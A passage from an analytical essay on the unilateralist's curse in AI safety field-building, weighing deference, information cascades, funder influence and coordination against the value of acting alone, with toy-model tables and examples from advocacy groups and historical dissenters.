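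People who haven't studied a plan may still give an opinion when asked. If all seven say no after a minute's thought, and such judgments are right only 55% of the time, the odds in favor fall from 28 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Their answers carry some weight, but much less than a simple count of two for and eight against would give them.

### When peers copy one another

Deference works only if some people form their beliefs independently. Suppose people give their opinions on the school program one after another, each weighing the opinions they have heard against their own assessment, which is right 84% of the time. If the first two agree, the third sides with them even if their own assessment differs, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that does the same. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the next two can start the same pattern by agreeing.

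Economists call this an information cascade. In this example, the group settles on the wrong answer about 3.4% of the time, no matter how many people join in. A majority vote among 21 people who had each judged independently would be wrong only about once in 8,000 cases. A founder who hears 21 people say the same thing may think they have 21 pieces of evidence when they have only two. A majority view also can't form if everyone waits to hear it before forming their own.

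The remedy is to defer in action while continuing to form and report one's own opinion. For example, *lukeprog's quick takes* distinguishes two views about the danger of AI. Lukeprog's own view since 2010 has been that building superintelligence under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His overall view, which partly defers to others who think about the subject, is more agnostic. A founder who collects only overall views will count some people's opinions several times, so it's better to ask what each person thought before hearing from the rest.

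After the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, participants disputed how independent their opinions were. In a February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 attendees who let the organizers publish their answers wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by prominent figures recommending this priority, and then polled them. He guessed that those invited represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

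An organizer replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any, though the organizer didn't have full data on this. Another critic suggested judging the meeting by whether it included the strongest dissenters from each camp, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organizers could largely settle the question about the memos by surveying people before sending them anything to read, but this wouldn't correct for who was invited.

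AI advisers raise the same problem. The essay on digital minds suggests that a founder could ask a language model that doesn't flatter its users some basic questions about a plan. This may uncover an obvious flaw, but ten founders who consult the same model don't get ten independent opinions.

### Coordination in AI safety up to 2026

Leaders in the field can consult one another in several ways. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* describes an invitation-only event for people who build the effective altruism community and related ones, with an agenda that included clarifying who was responsible for which project. If one group is responsible for school outreach, the other nine have a reason to leave it alone, although the result then depends on that group's judgment. The Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call* is a monthly video meeting where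 leaders of organizations discuss strategy. The host approves each registration, and 23 people had signed up for one of the calls.

Nobody seems to have published an example of a harmful launch that one of these meetings stopped. This is only weak evidence that the meetings don't work, because a group that drops a bad plan has little reason to announce it. One person who tried to coordinate American AI safety advocates found it somewhat helpful, but said that organizations with different funders, principles and interests won't unite behind one task just because they know each other's plans. The clearest public example of consultation changing a decision is still P.'s choice not to email Terence Tao.

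Coordination can also lead to more action. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI recently ran its first campaign coordinated across 12 national groups. Joint planning gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, but a mistake they all miss affects all 12 groups at once.

Advocates in Washington did act together, with disputed results. In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht's essay *The Flood*, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

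Leicht thinks the coalition had two defensible reasons for opposing the draft. It expected better terms later, as more states passed laws and the public grew more concerned. It also relied on the allies who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, including labor unions and child safety groups, and most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow safety rules. Leicht liked the draft but admits it would almost certainly have failed anyway, so the coalition's opposition may not have changed the outcome. He worries more that other politicians will avoid proposing compromises if they expect an advertising campaign against them.

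Leicht recommends separate organizations with different audiences, as he does in his argument against a mass movement, and adds that they should make uncorrelated bets even if they sometimes oppose one another. Supporters of consolidation reply that money should go to one coherent strategy, because Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't build a majority against labor and child safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks extra money adds little once a group has won over a few lawmakers.

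His proposal is the opposite of conformity, and in the model it would make a harmful initiative more likely. I think it is still reasonable for work whose failures would do little damage, such as a private pitch to a Republican senator. It is riskier for advertising, because one group's attack on a legislator can make others wary of the whole field, as Leicht fears has already happened. Groups could try different approaches in private and still consult one another before public campaigns.

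### The influence of funders and senior figures

Funders coordinate the field whether or not they mean to. Hazell describes grantmakers who advise organizations on strategy, bring them together to discuss questions such as the year's top policy priorities, and compare notes with other funders before deciding on grants. They can also make part of a grant depend on reaching milestones. He guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on work other than grantmaking. Funders' advice can be valuable because they see many groups' plans and can notice when two plans conflict.

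Founders can also find it hard to refuse a funder. Hazell warns that a grantmaker's badly worded email can carry more weight than intended. A founder who needs a grant next year may treat the funder's passing doubt as an instruction, and the funder may then mistake compliance for agreement. If several founders do this, the field appears to have reached a consensus when they have only followed one person's guess.

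In late 2024, lukeprog, whose team handled AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), debated this influence with a critic. Most of the organization's recommendations went to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. The critic estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He argued that the foundation had little interest in funding right-of-center groups, and that this discouraged founders from working with the political right. He also suspected that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could cost an organization funding, and said people needed to know this when deciding how openly to speak.

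lukeprog confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but said that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. Millions of dollars were available for it, in his account, and the shortage was of good proposals. He rejected the 95% figure, particularly for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share might be much lower there. lukeprog also said that staff often disagreed about grants and had never settled recommendations by majority vote. To answer doubts about whether staff and grantees felt free to criticize AI companies, he posted examples of them doing so, though a colleague had mistakenly included some journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

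Both accounts of the shortage fit the facts. A funder who receives few good proposals from the right may conclude that few exist, but founders who expect a refusal won't write any. His examples also don't answer the critic's main worry, because criticizing an AI company is different from criticizing one's own donor.

Refusals to fund can affect the field as much as advice does. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, announced that the group couldn't get money from traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days without new funding. The group lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, and he argued that closing would damage its relationships there and make later advocates' work harder. The donors may have had good reasons. But since funders advise one another, several refusals may reflect only one or two independent judgments, and an outsider can't tell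 how many.

One reader of the Open Philanthropy debate thought donors were entitled to refuse work that conflicted with their values, but that a funder so important to the field should be open about what it won't support. People who care about a neglected kind of work could then look for other donors, or earn the money to fund it themselves. Openness would also help founders interpret a refusal, because a donor's dislike of a category of work isn't evidence that a particular project would do harm.

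## The case for acting without agreement

Every remedy for the curse makes it harder for one person to act alone, so each would also have stopped some people who turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle. When they "backtest" the principle on history, they find it unclear whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm. Dissenters started much of what people now recognize as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries and institutions.

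### Ellsberg and other dissenters

Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have expected to lose and would have kept quiet.

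Bostrom and colleagues reply that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it should, because the successes are easier to remember than the failures. The successes may have been rarer but more extreme. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. If nineteen lone initiatives each did 1 unit of harm and a twentieth did 30 units of good, people might remember only the twentieth, but the twenty together would still have done a net 11 units of good.

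It can also be hard to tell which cases were successes. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he told nobody, and other scientists may have kept the same secret. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may still be too soon to judge his choice.

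They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, since many people outside the government might have favored the leak. This makes the leak consistent with the principle, but it also makes the principle easier to evade, because someone who wants to go ahead can usually think of a group that would approve. AI safety has the same problem. Transformer describes a field built on the idea that a small group of very smart people could save the world with "no help, input, or permission required". A member of that group who kept quiet about AI risk was deferring to colleagues, but from the public's point of view the whole group was acting alone.

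*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* extends the historical argument with examples of people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. It concludes that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the downsides in most areas, and that people who want to stop a project should point to specific harms instead of citing the curse.

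A commenter replied that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good, which wasn't true of the officials around Ellsberg, because many had taken part in what the papers revealed. It was even less true of the people Schindler and Tubman defied. Semmelweis fits the model better, since he and the doctors who rejected his advice to wash their hands all wanted their patients to live. But he could test handwashing on his own ward and count the deaths, and a public campaign can rarely be tested that way. The commenter thought the curse was more relevant to effective altruism, whose members joined because they had similar ideas of the common good.

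Other commenters argued that technology now lets individuals do irreversible damage on a global scale. One person replied that people in every age could have made the same claim.

### People may already hold back

Finally, Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse could be real even if people who acted alone have done more good than harm. Scholars in the past may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case a tendency to act too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Such deference may be less common today, at least in science, where people win prizes for originality.

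*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already correct for the curse without knowing it. If they instinctively conform more than a lone decision-maker should, they may conform about the right amount when several people can act. Adding a deliberate principle of conformity would then make them too cautious.

In the model, suppose any of five groups could start an initiative that is equally likely to have a true value of +1 or −1. Under the naive rule, the average result is +0.21 per idea. If all five groups are too timid to act on an estimate below +1, the average rises to +0.43, which is about as good as any threshold can achieve. If they then learn about the curse and raise their thresholds to +2, the average falls to +0.29, and no group starts 42% of the good ideas. In this example, correcting twice is worse than correcting once but still better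 than not correcting at all.

The value of dissenters also depends on why others hold back, and it is highest when the others all share the same mistake. If the five groups privately judge ideas well but are afraid to act, a majority vote would give an average of 0.47, because they could vote for an idea that none of them dared to start. But if they all underrate every idea by one unit, perhaps because they learned the same doubts from the same people, a vote gives only 0.25, while letting each group act on its own estimate gives 0.43.

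### Complaints from the field

In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) described a "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone has a veto, so the most pessimistic person decides. MacAskill, a philosopher who cofounded 80,000 Hours, thought effective altruists were generally too cautious. In his experience, one strong objection could make people feel irresponsible about going ahead even when they should. In the worst cases he had seen, people used the idea of unilateralism to argue against competition, as if every organization in the movement should have a monopoly.

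This is the clearest complaint that the idea of the curse, rather than general caution, has discouraged useful work. But MacAskill was writing about effective altruism as a whole and didn't name any abandoned project. He also thought harmful projects mostly came from people who sought power or didn't care what others thought, and such people are unlikely to follow a norm of conformity.

Linchuan Zhang, whose 2020 post *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* is on the EA Wiki's reading list, pointed out in a comment that the bureaucrat's curse is a special case of the unilateralist's curse. Zhang is right, because Bostrom and colleagues included cases where one person can block an action from the start. But the wiki's definition mentions only the danger of causing something harmful, so a reader who knows only this version could easily conclude that doing nothing is always safe.

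*The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, a forum post that applies the argument of Bostrom and colleagues to AI safety, uses the example of public warnings that AI will kill everyone, which it argues everybody else has already thought of and largely decided against. But the post also acknowledges that deferring to consensus would often have led to bad outcomes, and that many groups are already biased against acting alone.

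One reader replied that most people fail to act when an action would be only slightly good, so somebody has to be brave enough to start. Another pointed out that the people most willing to act alone are more likely to have overestimated the benefits. Both may be true, and founders can't easily tell whether they themselves are brave or overconfident.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes a project that went ahead despite an objection. Orpheus, who was working at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance about briefing congressional staff. Most thought the work was important and neglected but were unsure about it. Several were in favor, and one fairly prominent person explicitly said not to do it.

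Orpheus got the Center's approval and held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. The staffers were more open-minded than Orpheus had expected, and some shared draft work or made introductions, including to two members of Congress. About four of the staffers cared a lot about extinction risk and were also well placed to help with legislation. Orpheus warned that staffers are polite to everyone, so a meeting that left a bad impression might have looked like a success.

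One objection among that many advisers is weak evidence of harm. If 15 people independently judged an initiative with a true value of +1, the chance that at least one would think it harmful is more than 90%. Orpheus would not have travelled if every adviser had held a veto. Orpheus thought the field's culture was too dismissive of new policy efforts and had slowed them considerably. Orpheus also thought fears about clumsy newcomers were reasonable, but wanted experienced people to explain specific risks to newcomers instead of discouraging them.

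*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, makes similar complaints about more recent work. Senior people often told the author that an institution was already covered, when one person might have given a single talk there in 2023. To the author's knowledge, CeSIA was the first organization to give private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions. A founder would probably have been wrong to take others' inaction there as a warning, because hardly anyone had tried.

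The author also describes a joint submission by about ten civil society organizations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for international limits on dangerous uses of AI, yet the final text named no specific risk because the drafters worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA argued for two weeks that the text should name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Agreement had made the joint text so cautious that it left out the organizations' main concern, though the author doesn't say which submission had more influence.

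These complaints don't show how many good projects the field has lost. Orpheus and the head of CeSIA were each defending their own work, and neither blamed the unilateralist's curse by name. The British policy advocate who criticized the Long-Term Future Fund made a similar complaint about anonymous vetoes, but nobody knows how the projects the fund rejected would have turned out.

### When institutions catch mistakes

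Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that individuals often don't need to correct for the curse because institutions do it for them. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug molecule by computer search should almost certainly pass it on, even if it may have side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find them. Similarly, a market economy benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

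Armstrong names three situations where this protection is weak. The first is tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extreme disaster. Society is badly prepared for such rare events, and with so little data, experts rely on models that can produce very different estimates. The more these estimates differ, the worse the curse becomes. The second is when regulation is too weak to catch mistakes, as when companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s. The third is new technology, which often has no regulation at all. Armstrong thought that future AI would combine all three.

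He was writing about the technology, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to a campaign or a course about it. A field-builder can still ask what would catch a mistake. Reviewers can reject a weak research proposal before it does damage, and legislators can amend a badly drafted bill, though even a failed bill can provoke a backlash. A slogan or stunt reaches the public with no such check. Field-building also has its own tail risk, because outreach might persuade somebody to found another company that races to build powerful AI.

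### How the mix of ideas changes the answer

A commenter in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* calls the curse a "pro tanto" reason against having many independent funders, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. The error of funding bad projects has to be weighed against the error of rejecting good ones. Which error matters more depends partly on how many of the proposed projects are good.

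Suppose again that five groups consider a series of ideas, each with a true value of +1 or −1. If anyone can act, somebody starts almost all the good ideas and 58% of the harmful ones. The figures are 84% and 16% if one group decides for all five, and 97% and 3% under a majority vote. The table shows the average result per idea. For example, if half the ideas are good and anyone can act, the average is (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 0.58) = 0.21.

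| Share of ideas that are good | Anyone can act | One group decides | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.42 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

If most ideas are bad, letting anyone act is much worse than doing nothing. If 90% are good, it is better than letting one group decide and nearly as good as a vote. But organizing a vote takes time and effort. If this lowers the value of each vote by 0.05, voting gives 0.82 in the last row, which is worse than letting anyone act. In the middle row it gives 0.42, still twice as good as letting anyone act. Letting anyone act is then better than voting only when more than about 86% of ideas are good.

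A few extremely good ideas would strengthen the case for acting alone only if most people failed to see their value, for example because everyone had learned the same mistaken doubts. In the model, an idea with a true value of +3 is so obviously good that a majority almost never rejects it.

### Good and bad ideas in field-building

Nobody has measured what share of ideas in AI safety field-building are good, but *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, takes an optimistic view. Kidd argues that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, and that their view of rapid growth as risky discourages founders. He mentions an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. Leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

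One commenter used the unilateralist's curse to argue that AI safety founders should avoid risk, because their organizations, unlike ordinary startups, can do as much harm as good. Kidd replied that it would be hard for most new organizations to do significant harm, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a "toxic" advocacy group.

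Kidd counted about 150 organizations that promote AI safety and two startups that came out of the field and make training data or environments for AI companies. He allowed that there might be other harmful examples. A critic replied that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, and expected many more startups like the two Kidd named. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder.

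Even if Kidd's count is right, it doesn't show that most ideas are good, because it covers only organizations that exist, and many of them had to convince a funder first. In the model, if any of five groups could have started each organization, a record of 150 good organizations and two harmful ones would suggest that about 98% of the original ideas were good. If a majority vote had selected them, the same record would suggest only about 71%. A good record may therefore be evidence that selection filters out bad ideas. The count also gives every organization equal weight, but one company the size of OpenAI could matter more than the other 150 together.

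Small trials strengthen the case for letting people act. MacAskill imagines a funder who makes 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one leads to the discovery of a way to spend $100 million with 20% more effect than the funder's next-best option. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. This works because the failures are harmless. If each had also done about $100,000 worth of damage, the net gain would disappear.

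MacAskill's evidence shows how uncertain such calculations are. He cited FTX's success to argue that outreach had produced enormous returns, and he thought the community was managing the risk of harm well. FTX collapsed about six months later, which removed much of the evidence for his estimate.

A trial is also useful only if somebody learns from it. MacAskill praises No Lean Season, a global development charity that shut down and published its reasons after a randomized trial found less impact than its staff had hoped. Field-builders usually have less clear results, such as those from Arkose's surveys.

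A small course or a private meeting is probably closer to the 90% row, partly because most failures would waste money without doing much damage. A national campaign is probably closer to the 50% row, since informed people disagree about whether many campaigns do good or harm. These are guesses, but they suggest that the field needs different rules for different projects.

The model may also understate the value of several groups acting when the work requires repetition. The CeSIA post cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The post argues that policymakers need to hear the same point from several independent people, and that funders should stop treating this as redundancy. If so, a second or third group that brings the same concern to an official may add nearly as much as the first, although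 ten clumsy groups could also annoy that official more than one would.

### What a delay costs

According to the CeSIA post, a catastrophe could plausibly be only a few years away, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model has opened a brief window of attention among policymakers. The post counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, a number that has doubled roughly every five and a half months. A group that spends six months seeking agreement may find that the debate has moved on.

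Suppose an initiative's benefits would arrive evenly over the next three years, and after that it would be too late to help. If 90% of ideas are good, a majority vote among the five groups is worth holding only if it delays action by less than about five weeks. If half the ideas are good, the vote is worth a delay of up to about 20 months. With ten years left and 90% good ideas, the five-week limit would rise to nearly four months. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a reason to decide faster, but in this example the share of good ideas matters much more than the time left.

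Short timelines also make mistakes harder to repair. A failed campaign that makes legislators avoid the subject for a year uses up a tenth of the remaining time if there are ten years left, but a third if there are three. The CeSIA post responds to the fear of a backlash by pointing out that AI policy is already partisan and regulation already flawed. That is a good reason not to wait for ideal conditions, but a clumsy campaign could still alienate the Republicans who support AI safety legislation.

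Asking for advice usually takes much less time than winning everyone's agreement. Orpheus started working on AI governance in March 2023, consulted 10 to 20 people, and was meeting congressional staff by May.
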